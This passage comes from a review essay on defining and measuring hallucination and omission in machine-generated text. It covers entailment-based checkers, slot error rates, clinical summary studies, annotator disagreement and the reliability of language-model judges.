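4. It labels the text "omission and hallucination", and gives the lowest of the entailment probabilities, 0.04, as its confidence that the text is fine.

Checking for missing facts is more informative than checking for unsupported text. The record is already divided into facts, so the program can identify which one is missing. Because the text is not divided this way, the program reports only that something in it is unsupported.

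The Blue Spice example is a reason for caution about using the NLI model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers to separate van Deemter's independent texts from contradictory ones. The record doesn't mention children, so the right answer for the last check is neutral, but in the 2020 paper the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.72. In Dušek's 2021 slides, the same pair of texts gets 0.99 for neutral. The test's result is the same in both cases because it depends only on whether entailment is the most probable answer, but a test that relied on the other two answers would have given different results.

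### How often is the test right?

Dušek and Kasner tried the method on the output of systems from two public competitions. WebNLG consists of short texts about encyclopedic facts, for which crowd workers had rated how well each text matched its data on a scale from 1 to 3. Dušek and Kasner treated an average of 2.5 or more as correct. For the restaurant descriptions of the E2E challenge, they compared their results with those of the slot-error script, a program with hand-written patterns for the phrases that express each field. They also tested a version with one crude template for every fact ("The food of x is Italian"):

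| Data | Texts | Compared with | Agreement | Agreement with one crude template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, correct or not | 2,230 | Human ratings | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| E2E, correct or not | 13,230 | Slot-error script | 93.3% | 87.4% |
| E2E, four labels | 13,230 | Slot-error script | 91.1% | 84.6% |

A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the test was wrong, so the test may be better than the mediocre WebNLG figure suggests. Dušek and Kasner checked 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each data set. On WebNLG, they judged that the test was right in 42 cases and the human rating in 51. On E2E, the test was right in 45 and the script in 34. In most of the remaining cases, both were wrong or it was unclear which was right. On the generous assumption that both were right whenever they agreed, the test's real accuracy would be about 87% on WebNLG and 95% on E2E.

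Judgments of a simple sentence can differ for many reasons. Crowd workers gave low ratings to accurate texts that were clumsily written. The script wrongly marked a restaurant's family-friendliness as omitted because it had no pattern for "for all the family". The NLI model labeled "adult only" a hallucination when the record stated that the restaurant was not family-friendly. Most people would accept "adult only" as a loose paraphrase, but the label is strictly defensible, since a place can be unsuitable for children without banning them. Other mistakes came from bad templates. "Aenir is written in English" is a correct sentence about a novel, but the template had produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language", and the model failed to recognize that this was about a book.

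Dušek and Kasner were grading their own system, so it is useful that Huidrom, Dušek and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in *Two Reproductions of a Human-Assessed Comparative Evaluation*. The original pair judged the same cases again, and then two new people judged them. The test was right in 48 and 44 of the E2E cases and in 40 and 35 of the WebNLG cases, so the overall finding holds up fairly well. Agreement on particular cases was worse, especially on WebNLG, where the original pair reached the same verdict as before only half the time, compared with 81% on E2E. It is therefore unrealistic to expect a checker to agree with people 95% of the time on such data, because people don't agree with their own earlier verdicts that often.

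The method also does worse on more varied writing. Its results matched expert annotations for 97.8% of 400 outputs from one family of neural generators, but for only 70% of 200 descriptions written by crowd workers.

### What newer checkers do better

The main improvement since 2020 is that checkers can now point to the unsupported content. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, trained language models to label each fact in the data as correct, incorrect or omitted, and to list any extra facts they find in the text. From these labels they calculate two scores:

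- precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra)
- recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted)

In one example, the data contain five facts about Marie Curie. The text gets three right, gives the wrong birthplace and leaves out the year of her death. It also adds two facts, that she moved to Paris and that Pierre Curie was her husband. Precision is 3/6, or 0.5, and recall is 3/5, or 0.6. The two additions lower precision even though they are true.

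The best version of this checker had a correlation of 0.89 with human precision scores on WebNLG texts, compared with 0.73 for Dušek and Kasner's 2020 test. But a larger version of the same checker reached only 0.60, which makes the improvement less certain. On the restaurant descriptions, Dušek and Kasner's test was as good as the new checker at recognizing texts with no errors.

Additions remain the hardest errors to catch. When Efimov-Zhang and colleagues planted errors in WebNLG data, their best checkers scored about 97 out of 100 at identifying omitted and incorrect facts but about 82 at identifying extra ones. GPT-5.1, prompted to do the same job without special training, scored 82 on omitted facts and 18 on extra ones. The scoring was strict, since a checker had to reproduce the extra fact exactly, but additions are also harder to find because the checker has to extract the text's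 claims rather than go through a list of facts it was given.

Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in language models used as judges. They examined descriptions of 110 WebNLG records written by T5-large, an older model trained specifically for the task, and Nemotron-3-Ultra, a recent general model given a prompt and a few examples. T5-large contradicted its data or garbled a name in 10 texts. One judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, caught all 10 errors, and another, GLM-5.3-Flash, caught 8. Nemotron made no such errors, but it added plausible details that weren't in the data in 9 texts, as T5-large did in 3. The judges flagged 1 of these 12 texts.

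The sample is small, and one person did most of the annotation. I would still take the result seriously if it holds for other models, because it suggests that the errors recent models still make are the ones their automatic judges tend to miss. In van Deemter's terms, contradictions have become rare and easy to detect, and the remaining errors are text that is too strong, meaning that it says more than the source supports.

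### What entailment leaves out

Even a perfect entailment checker would miss things that matter to a reader. Van Deemter observes that the classification records whether a text adds or omits information but not how much. A description can be "too strong" whether it contains one invented adjective or ten invented sentences. Counting facts, as Efimov-Zhang and colleagues do, partly fixes this, but it gives every fact the same weight, so in advice to doctors a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong room number.

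The classes also don't capture relevance. "The cat is on the mat" and "x is a vegetarian restaurant" are both logically independent of the restaurant record, so they belong to the same class, although the first would be a much stranger error for a program to make.

Vague words are a problem because entailment requires a yes-or-no answer. A temperature above 22 °C probably implies a warm day in Dublin, but probably not in Dubai. Dušek and Kasner found this problem with prices, where the NLI model did not classify "cheap" as entailed by a restaurant record that gave a price range of less than £20.

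Finally, the checks are based on a text's literal meaning. Van Deemter gives the example of a weather report that forecasts "wall-to-wall sunshine". The data for a sunny day include nothing about walls, so a checker that interprets the phrase literally would report a hallucination, even though readers understand the forecast and it matches its source.

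## Why count only hallucination and leave omission out?

Van Deemter uses the courtroom oath to describe accuracy, so an accurate text should convey the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. Defining accuracy as faithfulness replaces the truth with the source. Narrowing the definition further, to hallucination alone, drops "the whole truth", so a text is accurate if it adds nothing to its source, however much it leaves out. Dušek and Kasner required a text to mention "all" and "only" the input facts, and the narrower definition drops the first requirement. The sentence "x is an Italian restaurant", which was an error under their definition because it omits the price, now counts as accurate.

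Schmidtová's 2023 proposal still counted omission as an inaccuracy, and her evaluation method would have reported any piece of data it could not match to a phrase in the text. She also criticized an existing metric for being unable to handle omission. Rosen's 2024 review mentions the restriction to hallucination but not the arguments for it, so all but the first of the reasons below are reconstructions. The first is documented in earlier work by Schmidtová's supervisor.

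### The case for leaving omission out

The documented reason is that some texts have to omit things. Dušek's 2021 slides define both hallucination and omission as accuracy errors, but add that omissions are allowed in summarization and in data-to-text systems that select which data to mention. An omission from a summary is an error only if the missing information was important enough to include, and checking entailment can't determine that. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, makes the same point about medical records. Transcription only has to match what people said, but deciding what a record can safely omit takes judgment. People also disagree about additions, but those disagreements are about what the source supports rather than what is important.

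Another likely reason is that one criterion can then serve both of Schmidtová's tasks. A data-to-text program given three fields should mention all three, while a summarizer should leave some things out, but neither should invent anything. Huidrom (2025), in *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, makes a similar choice for data-to-text generation alone. Her taxonomy of semantic errors includes omission, but she defines semantic consistency as the input entailing everything the output conveys. Taken literally, this definition counts a text as semantically consistent even if it contains an omission, which her taxonomy classes as a semantic error.

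Researchers may also have left omission out because of how they mark errors. By 2024 Schmidtová and her colleagues had built factgenie, a tool for highlighting the faulty words in a text, and an omission has no words to highlight. The same difficulty arises in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), where a language model has to copy out the text of each error and label it incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other, with no label for omissions.

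Finally, one might argue that additions do more harm to a reader who never sees the source. Someone who reads that x is vegetarian may book a table, while someone who reads nothing about the price can look it up. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), the Prague group's hotel study, gives this some support, since incorrect and uncheckable statements carried the greatest business risk. But it came after the narrowing, and the hotel's risk is different from the guest's. A hotel that advertises a pool it doesn't have will get complaints, whereas one that forgets to mention a real pool loses a few bookings at most. A guest might care more about an omission, such as a description that leaves out the building site next door.

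### What the restaurant generators got wrong

Schmidtová's supervisor had already found that omission could be the main problem in data-to-text generation. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) reports the data-cleaning experiment, which used the E2E restaurant records. The crowd workers had often left fields out of their descriptions. One record described Cotto, a riverside coffee shop with English food, but one worker wrote only that it was a cheap, one-star coffee shop near the Portland Arms. The cleaning script changed each record to match its sentence, so here it deleted the food and the area.

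The researchers then measured the slot error rate (SER), where a slot is a field in the record:

SER = (added + missing + wrong values) / total number of slots

They also retrained the generator on data in which they had corrected only one kind of mismatch. The results for the basic generator on the original test records, in percent, were:

| Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong value | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
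| Original | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 15.94 |
| Only added information corrected | 0.01 | 13.08 | 0.00 | 13.09 |
| Only missing information corrected | 0.14 | 2.26 | 0.22 | 2.61 |
| Fully corrected | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

Omissions made up 99% of the original errors, and correcting the examples with missing information brought most of the improvement. If only hallucinations (added and wrong values) had been counted, cleaning the data would have seemed to make the output worse, because the error rate would have risen from 0.17% to 0.41%.

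Those rates are too small to show that cleaning caused hallucinations. A stronger version of the generator, which produced several candidate sentences and picked the one that seemed to match the record best, went from 0.17% to 0.10% on the same count. Its full SER fell from 4.27% to 0.12%, so here too counting only hallucinations misses nearly all of the improvement. When Dušek and colleagues checked 100 of this version's outputs by hand, they found 22 missing fields and no added or wrong ones. After full cleaning, they found no missing, added or wrong fields, only five slight lapses in fluency.

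These systems are old, and the pattern was not universal even then. Another generator in the same study, SC-LSTM, had an SER of 31.51%, and about 40% of its errors were added or wrong values. Dušek and colleagues also noted that researchers in image captioning, sports reporting, translation and question answering mostly reported hallucinations. One possible explanation they gave for the omissions was that test records were longer than training records, averaging 6.91 fields compared with 5.52.

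A more recent comparison is closer to an even split. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, had language models write a rule-based text generator in Python, which then ran without any neural network. Six experts checked its descriptions of 100 WebNLG records, along with those of two neural systems. The table gives the percentage of texts with each kind of error:

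| System | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained for the task | 22 | 40 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3, given a prompt | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Python program written by GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If only hallucinations count, the Python program makes no errors, even though 6% of its texts omit a fact they should contain. Lango and Dušek gave the faulty cases to two software engineers, who corrected the code for all of them, nearly always within five minutes per case. The engineers could do this only because the annotators had recorded the omissions.

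### A perfect score for an empty text

If only hallucination counts, a program can get a perfect score by writing nothing. An empty text makes no claims, so the source trivially supports all of them. For the three-field record of x:

| Text | Facts omitted | Facts added | Accurate if only hallucination counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| x is a restaurant. | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| x is an affordable Italian restaurant. | 0 | 0 | Yes |
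| x is an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant. | 0 | 1 | No |

Only the last sentence fails, even though a diner would learn more from it than from either of the first two and "vegetarian" might be true.

The problem also affects non-empty texts, because removing a claim usually makes hallucination less likely. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A text with three claims is free of hallucination 94% of the time, and a text with thirty claims only 55% of the time. A developer who selects for this score alone will therefore favour short texts. However, deleting words can also introduce a hallucination. If a source describes a restaurant as cheap at lunchtime and the text drops "at lunchtime", the resulting claim is broader than the source supports, and a good hallucination check should catch it.

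The FACTS tests address this loophole by having the language models that act as judges also decide whether a response properly addresses the request. A response that doesn't is counted as inaccurate, even if the source supports every word. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report full of statistics and case studies. The response says that wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, "but it has some challenges too". The report supports all of this, but the user has learned almost nothing.

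*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) reports that this extra check lowered scores by 1–5% in the first version of the test, so evasive answers were evidently not very common among the models of the time. But this result doesn't show what would happen if developers trained models to maximize the score without the check.

The loophole also undermines Schmidtová's argument that faithfulness measures whether users of a dialogue system received the information they asked for. If a user asks what x costs and the system replies that x is an Italian restaurant, the reply contains no hallucination but doesn't give the price. The argument holds only if faithfulness also includes a check for omission, which is missing from the narrower definition.

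### Misleading by leaving things out

An omission can also give a reader a false belief. Van Deemter gives two examples, which he classifies with terms from work on the logic of lying by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig. In one, a weather forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, and listeners conclude that there won't be one. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The listener believes that if a hurricane were coming, the forecast would mention it.
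2. The forecast doesn't mention one.
3. The listener infers that no hurricane is coming, which is false.

Sakama and colleagues call this withholding information. The other example, from their own work, is a half-truth, in which a man boasts of having a permanent position at a company but doesn't mention that the company is almost bankrupt. His statement is true, but the listener takes a permanent position to imply something false that the man never said, presumably that the job is secure.

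Neither text contains a hallucination. An omission check would catch the missing hurricane if the forecaster's data included it, but it would catch the missing bankruptcy only if the source included the company's finances. A program working from a staff list could therefore produce the half-truth and pass both the hallucination check and the omission check.

The hurricane example also suggests a way to decide which omissions matter without ranking every fact by importance. Omitting a fact is likely to mislead when readers would expect the text to mention it if it were true. Few people would conclude anything from a restaurant description that doesn't give a price. But if a patient summary doesn't mention allergies, a doctor may conclude that the patient has none.

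This weakens the argument that additions are worse for a reader who never sees the source. A sceptical diner can question the word "vegetarian" because it appears in the text, but a doctor who reads a summary without the allergy has nothing to question. When van Deemter wrote about these cases, he thought that no existing inference system could identify withheld information or half-truths, and he expected human annotators to disagree about them substantially.

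### Omissions in clinical summaries

Most of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals use language models to summarize patient records. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) reports that evaluations now find that the most common failure in these summaries is omitting clinically important information.

Ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, tried a summarizing tool built into the hospital's record system. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) analysed the physicians' written comments on 147 summaries and counted 46 about missing information and 5 about hallucinations or other errors. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of its source notes included this. The most striking hallucination was the description of a patient's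 narrowed heart valve as moderate when the cardiology note had it as severe.

The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could process only 8,192 tokens, including its own output. Kahl and colleagues coded 27 further comments as complaints about this limit. A current model could process far more of the record, so the ratio of 46 to 5 shouldn't be applied to it. The figures also include only the problems that physicians noticed and chose to write about. If missing information is harder to detect than hallucination, as Kahl and colleagues believe, the true number of omissions was probably higher.

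Studies that checked the texts systematically also found more omissions than hallucinations, but the gap was smaller. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes work by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences of machine-written notes from 18 experimental set-ups and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The two rates may not be directly comparable, because a checker looks for hallucinations in the note and for omissions in the source. The clinicians judged 44% of the hallucinations significant enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care, so the lower rate doesn't mean hallucinations matter less.

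In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarize 100 emergency visits, and both models left out relevant information. Kahl and colleagues cite clinically relevant omissions in 47% of summaries. On average, though, the individual errors had a low potential for harm. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that only 6.8% of machine-written discharge summaries at a Dutch academic hospital received low scores for completeness, and that the cause was omission, not fabrication.

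The clearest result for stronger models comes from a related task. Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, gave four models 24 research papers on a possible viral cause of breast cancer and a long questionnaire about each. In the written answers, GPT-5 had 67 omissions and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 68, but neither had any hallucinations. Under a definition that counts only hallucination, these answers had no errors. However, the researchers counted an omission whenever an answer lacked something the experts had included, and they considered many of these omissions minor. The answers date from November 2025, so newer models may well do better.

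Errors of commission sometimes outnumber omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that an AI scribe that watched and listened to simulated interviews about patients' medication made 36 errors of commission and 10 of omission in 2,160 items. For example, it confused one combination drug with another. The scribe had to record specific details such as drug names, strengths and dates of birth, so it had fewer decisions to make about what to include than a system summarizing a long patient history would.

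Some published figures also depend on how researchers define hallucination. *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 article on AI scribes, notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies, while others also count omissions. A hospital that compares two products by their advertised hallucination rates may therefore be comparing different things.

### Would a separate score be enough?

A defender of the narrower definition can reply that researchers can keep the word "hallucination" for unsupported content and still report omissions under another name. For example, *OpeNLGauge* (2025), a method for evaluating generated text with language models, treats faithfulness as equivalent to precision and scores coverage of the data separately.

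For data-to-text generation this is a good answer, and better than adding all the errors together as the slot error rate does. Lango and Dušek also had a language model check the systems on the full WebNLG test set. It found additions in 2.9% of the GPT-4.1 program's texts and omissions in 11.1%, compared with 4.4% and 8.0% for the prompted Llama 3.3. Which system is better depends on whether a user would rather have a missing fact or an invented one, and a combined score would ignore that preference. The exact figures need some caution because the judge was also Llama 3.3, and the human check found equal omission rates.

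But a separate score helps only if people look at it. If "semantic accuracy" means the absence of hallucination, the GPT-4.1 program is the more accurate system, and its omissions are treated as a secondary issue of coverage. That use of "accuracy" is misleading when the text is supposed to express the whole record.

Summaries are harder to score because someone has to decide what was important. Lin and Welch trained a program on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models came into wide use, so that it could predict which sentences of a patient's notes a clinician would include. Given a machine-written summary, the program finds the sentences in the notes with the highest predicted importance and reports any that the summary doesn't cover. It predicted clinicians' choices better than every alternative they tested, including a language model instructed to judge importance. Checking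 one summary takes less than 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13, so expense is no longer much of a reason to leave omissions unmeasured.

A general-purpose model may miss omissions even when asked to look for them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, calls this weakness "omission blindness". This seems to conflict with the finding by Efimov-Zhang and colleagues that GPT-5.1 was much better at identifying omitted facts than extra ones. The results may differ because their checker had a short list of facts to go through, all of which belonged in the text, while a patient's notes contain no such list.

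Learning from past summaries also has a weakness, because the program will treat whatever clinicians habitually left out as unimportant. One of the San Diego summaries didn't mention a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, although she had changed medication for it, and the physician wondered whether the model was biased against recording women's symptoms. If the clinicians' summaries tended to omit such symptoms, a detector trained on those summaries would probably not flag the omission.

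Separate scores are least useful for half-truths. The man's permanent position would count as one supported claim and his employer's finances as one missing fact, but the harm comes from mentioning the first without the second. To catch this, a checker would have to work out what a reader is likely to conclude from the whole text and test that conclusion against the source.

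## Where is the line between inference and hallucination in practice?

A source-based definition works only if people can agree on what a source supports. They usually can when the source is a three-field record and the output is a plain sentence. Longer texts contain paraphrases, conclusions and assumptions about what readers already know, and someone has to decide which of these the source supports. Researchers have mostly left this decision to annotators, often without explaining how to make it.

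### What researchers asked annotators to judge

Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, searched 12,418 papers published from 2019 to 2024 at the main conferences and in two journals of computational linguistics, and found 731 that mentioned both hallucination and human evaluation. They ranked these papers by how often they used the terms, went through the top 150 by hand, and kept those in which people had judged hallucinations in text. After they dropped six papers that reused older annotations, 61 papers remained, with 64 evaluations, 31 of them of summarization.

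Most researchers compared the output with its source, although question-answering researchers used a wider mix of references. Only seven papers used external knowledge, and in eleven it was unclear what the annotators had compared the text with. Schmidtová's first step, narrowing accuracy to faithfulness, is therefore close to normal practice.

The reporting was poor. Five papers gave no definition of hallucination, and only six showed examples in their guidelines. One paper defined a score of 0 as "no stuff that is not factual". Another, on hospital discharges, asked annotators to look for missing information as well as incorrect information, so it counted omissions as hallucinations. Of the 64 evaluations, 27 gave no figure for how well annotators agreed, 20 had high agreement, 15 medium and 2 low. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers who got low agreement often left it out.

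They recommend that every definition specify three things:

- **Grounding criterion:** what the annotator compares the text with, which can be the input, external knowledge or the rest of the same text.
- **Verifiability standard:** whether a statement has to contradict the reference to count as a hallucination, or whether it is enough that nobody can verify it.
- **Granularity:** whether there is one yes-or-no label or several types of error.

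Suppose that x in the earlier example, "x is an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant", really serves no meat. If the annotator compares the sentence with the record, "vegetarian" is a hallucination if anything unverifiable counts as one, but not if only contradictions do. If the annotator compares the sentence with the restaurant itself, "vegetarian" isn't a hallucination under either standard.

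Stating all three axes would prevent many misunderstandings, but two teams could make the same choices and still disagree, because the axes don't specify how much an annotator may infer when verifying a statement.

### Four hard cases

The table compares two ways of judging. A strict reader flags anything the source doesn't guarantee, including anything the text merely implies. A lenient reader accepts anything that is literally correct or reasonable given the source.

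| Case | Source | Text | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable inference | Two friends agree to meet at restaurant x at eight in the evening. | They are going to have dinner. | Hallucination | Acceptable |
| Subjective word | The beach is 10 km from the hotel. | The hotel is close to the beach. | Hallucination | Acceptable |
| Background knowledge | Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986. | Nicklaus has won the Masters six times. | Hallucination | Acceptable |
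| True but misleading | Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points against the Grizzlies. | Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15. | Hallucination | Acceptable |

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) calls steps like the one in the dinner example circumstantial inferences. They supply details that the speakers left out because both knew them. Human note-takers often make such inferences and are usually right, but the two friends in the dinner example could be waiters starting a shift. A lenient reader has to decide how probable an inference must be, and a general rule is hard to find because the answer depends on the subject. A reader's comment on a blog post about hallucination gives a medical example. If a patient's record lists type 1 diabetes, a summary can describe the patient as insulin-dependent, because everyone with type 1 needs insulin.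 If the record lists type 2, the same description is a hallucination unless the record also mentions insulin dependence. For medical notes, the strict reading seems better, since a doctor can draw the inference without help and will know that it is an inference.

Whether a subjective word counts as a hallucination depends on what the text is for. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, tested automatic checkers on texts from the travel company Expedia. One rule required adjectives in the text to be synonymous with adjectives in the source, but the instructions for writing property descriptions let the model choose expressive adjectives. A good description could therefore break the rule, and all the checkers had trouble with this task. Jing and colleagues concluded that the rules should be adapted to each use.

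The Masters example comes from Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. The winner of the Masters golf tournament receives a green jacket, so a golf fan will consider the sentence fully supported and other readers won't. Ding and colleagues' solution is to give such sentences their own label. Let D be the document, E external knowledge about the world and s a sentence in the summary, and let ⊨ stand for "entails":

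- s is supported if D ⊨ s.
- s is contradicting if D ⊨ not-s.
- s is out-dependent if D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do.
- s is fabricated if D entails neither s nor not-s, and D and E together do not entail s.

An additional "ambiguous" label covers sentences that would get different labels under different interpretations. One summary described a factory that "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move.

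Two graduate students applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. They labeled about 74% as supported, 15% as contradicting or fabricated, 9% as out-dependent and under 1% as ambiguous. For GPT-5, about 6% of sentences were contradicting or fabricated, and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. Its rate of unfaithful sentences is about 6% if only the first group counts and 22% if both do, so a published rate means little unless readers know whether sentences that rely on background knowledge were counted as unfaithful.

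The extra label makes annotation harder. One practical argument for judging against the source was that annotators don't have to find out what is true, but Ding and colleagues' annotators had to search the web and cite a reliable page to tell an out-dependent sentence from a fabricated one. The scheme also treats knowledge of the language as part of the document, so someone must still decide whether understanding "green jacket" takes knowledge of English or of golf. Probable inferences still count as fabricated, including "dinner", because the conversation and general knowledge together don't guarantee that the friends will eat.

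At the other extreme, some facts are common knowledge, such as that a patient has one heart, and nobody needs to look them up. The comment on diabetes also lists such facts, and notes that some hold only if there is no information to the contrary. For example, a summarizer can assume that a patient has two arms unless the record mentions an amputation. If the source mentions only "the arms", a strict reader would have to flag "both arms" in the summary. Almost no one would want this, so even strict annotators tolerate some background knowledge.

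The basketball example is different because every word of the text is correct. Reiter's September 2025 blog post, *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, takes the example from his earlier work with Thomson. Most readers will assume that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, but he played for their opponents. Reiter would count any statement that leads the reader to a false belief as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. This definition would cover some of the half-truths that a check for unsupported claims misses. But it makes the verdict depend on the reader, since a fan who knows Thomas's team won't be misled.

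A check based on literal entailment is strict in the first three cases and lenient in this one. It rejects "dinner", which is probably true, and accepts the sentence about Thomas, which will probably mislead readers. Telling annotators to be stricter or more lenient therefore isn't enough to solve the problem. They also need to know whether to judge a sentence's literal meaning or what a reader will infer from it.

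### How many texts contain errors?

Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, tested how well language models write from data they are unlikely to have seen in training. They downloaded new records of five kinds: weather forecasts, phone specifications, ice hockey results, health statistics and facts about entities in Wikidata, a public database. For each of 100 test records of each kind, they prompted GPT-3.5 and three open models with 7 billion parameters each to write a short paragraph without adding any information.

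A hundred crowdworkers then highlighted errors in 20 texts each. They labeled the highlighted words as incorrect (contradicting the data), not checkable, misleading or other, which included poor style. GPT-4 did the same job separately. The table shows the percentage of texts with at least one error:

| Model | Incorrect (people) | Not checkable (people) | Misleading (people) | Any error (people) | Any error (GPT-4) |
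|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 17.4 | 85.6 | 94.0 |
| Mistral | 53.6 | 49.6 | 20.6 | 81.2 | 93.0 |
| Zephyr | 46.8 | 42.2 | 16.2 | 75.6 | 89.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 38.0 | 28.8 | 12.6 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

On average, people found an error in just over 80% of the open models' texts. The number and kind of errors depended on the data. Weather texts had the most, averaging more than eight each. Texts based on the short Wikidata records had few contradictions (0.11 per text) but many additions that nobody could check (1.01 per text).

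The guidelines include a borderline case about a phone that comes in black, blue and grey. The text says it "is available in black color", and Kasner and Dušek label this misleading. The data entail the sentence, so an entailment check would pass it, but a customer may conclude that black is the only choice.

People and GPT-4 each marked about 21% of all words as errors, but they chose the same words and the same label for only about 6%. The correlation between them was 0.26 for individual words, 0.52 for whole texts and 0.93 for the averages of the five kinds of data. The correlation between two people who marked the same 100 texts was only a little higher for individual words, at 0.36. These error annotations are therefore fairly trustworthy when averaged over many texts, but not for judging a particular phrase.

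Later models do much better. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent reran the test for *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* with GPT-5.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.6 errors per text and the open model Qwen3-32B about 1.0. In 2024, with GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-3.5 had averaged 2.4 and the open models between 3.6 and 4.1. The comparison is rough because the judges were different, but the improvement is too large for the change of judge to explain all of it. Three people also checked 240 of the new texts. They agreed well on which texts contained incorrect facts (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement on "not checkable" and "misleading", the labels that cover most of the hard cases, was much lower and even negative.

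Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had nine newer open models write texts from short sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. Some of the facts were real and others were altered or invented. Kimi K3, a language model, graded each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The two largest models, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, averaged 4.90 and 4.96, and Kimi found unsupported information in less than 1% of their texts. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found it in 3% to 11% of the same texts, depending on whether the writing model had taken the facts to be real, invented or altered.

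On texts set aside for checking, Kimi agreed with human graders much better than DeepSeek did (a weighted kappa of 0.71 against 0.35), so its lower figure is more credible, although it was also somewhat more lenient than the humans. The choice of judge could have changed the main finding of Kochelka and colleagues, who tested whether models are less faithful to facts that contradict what they learned in training. Altering the facts lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 points in Kimi's grades, but by 0.18 in DeepSeek's.

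In 2024, four out of five texts contained an error, so how annotators treated a word like "close" mattered little. The best models now rarely contradict a short record, so borderline cases probably make up a larger share of what judges flag, and the measured error rate depends more on the judge's standard.

### Hotel highlights

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood studied "highlights", one-sentence advertisements that a language model writes from hotel descriptions for the travel site trivago. Highlights are supposed to be flattering, so the researchers didn't count a phrase like "a local gem" as an error. They did count "close" as potentially misleading for an attraction 10 km away. They classed "a 15-minute drive" as not checkable when the description gave only the distance, because the speed of the journey was unknown.

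Two of 124 paid crowdworkers marked errors in each of 496 highlights written by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The workers found no errors in 58% of the highlights. They found something uncheckable in 20%, something misleading in 19%, and something incorrect in 7%.

These figures almost certainly overstate the problem. Each worker also saw two test items. One was a highlight for a hotel in Dubai that promised views across the Hudson River, and 76% of workers marked an error in it, though only 39% chose the label "incorrect". The other had no errors, and only 51% left it unmarked. Only a third of the workers passed both tests, even though the researchers had run three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing. Experts at the company then examined 60 of the marked passages and judged that 32 contained no error. The researchers suspect that workers marked information as an error when they couldn't quickly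 find it in a long description. The exercise cost nearly £800, and the researchers concluded that a few trusted annotators or a smaller sample would have been a better use of the money.

Pre-selecting workers doesn't solve the problem either. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used only crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task. When the researchers reviewed 108 of these workers' error marks, they judged 49 to be correct, 17 to be real problems with the wrong label, and 31 to be wrong.

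Language models gave even less consistent results on the hotel highlights. GPT-4o marked errors in 475 of the 496, while o3-mini marked errors in only 4. The few annotations from o3-mini were accurate, but GPT-4o often gave nonsensical reasons for its own. When the researchers told the model to accept rounded numbers and stronger adjectives, it marked even more errors. Kasner and colleagues saw similar behavior in models that flagged rounded values as misleading and a phrase like "long-lasting usage" as a factual error.

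### Alternatives to a yes-or-no label

Reiter's main complaint is that most research treats hallucination as binary. One of his objections is that errors differ in severity. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong treatment, but wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably won't affect the patient's care. A system that hallucinates more can therefore be better if fewer of its hallucinations are harmful.

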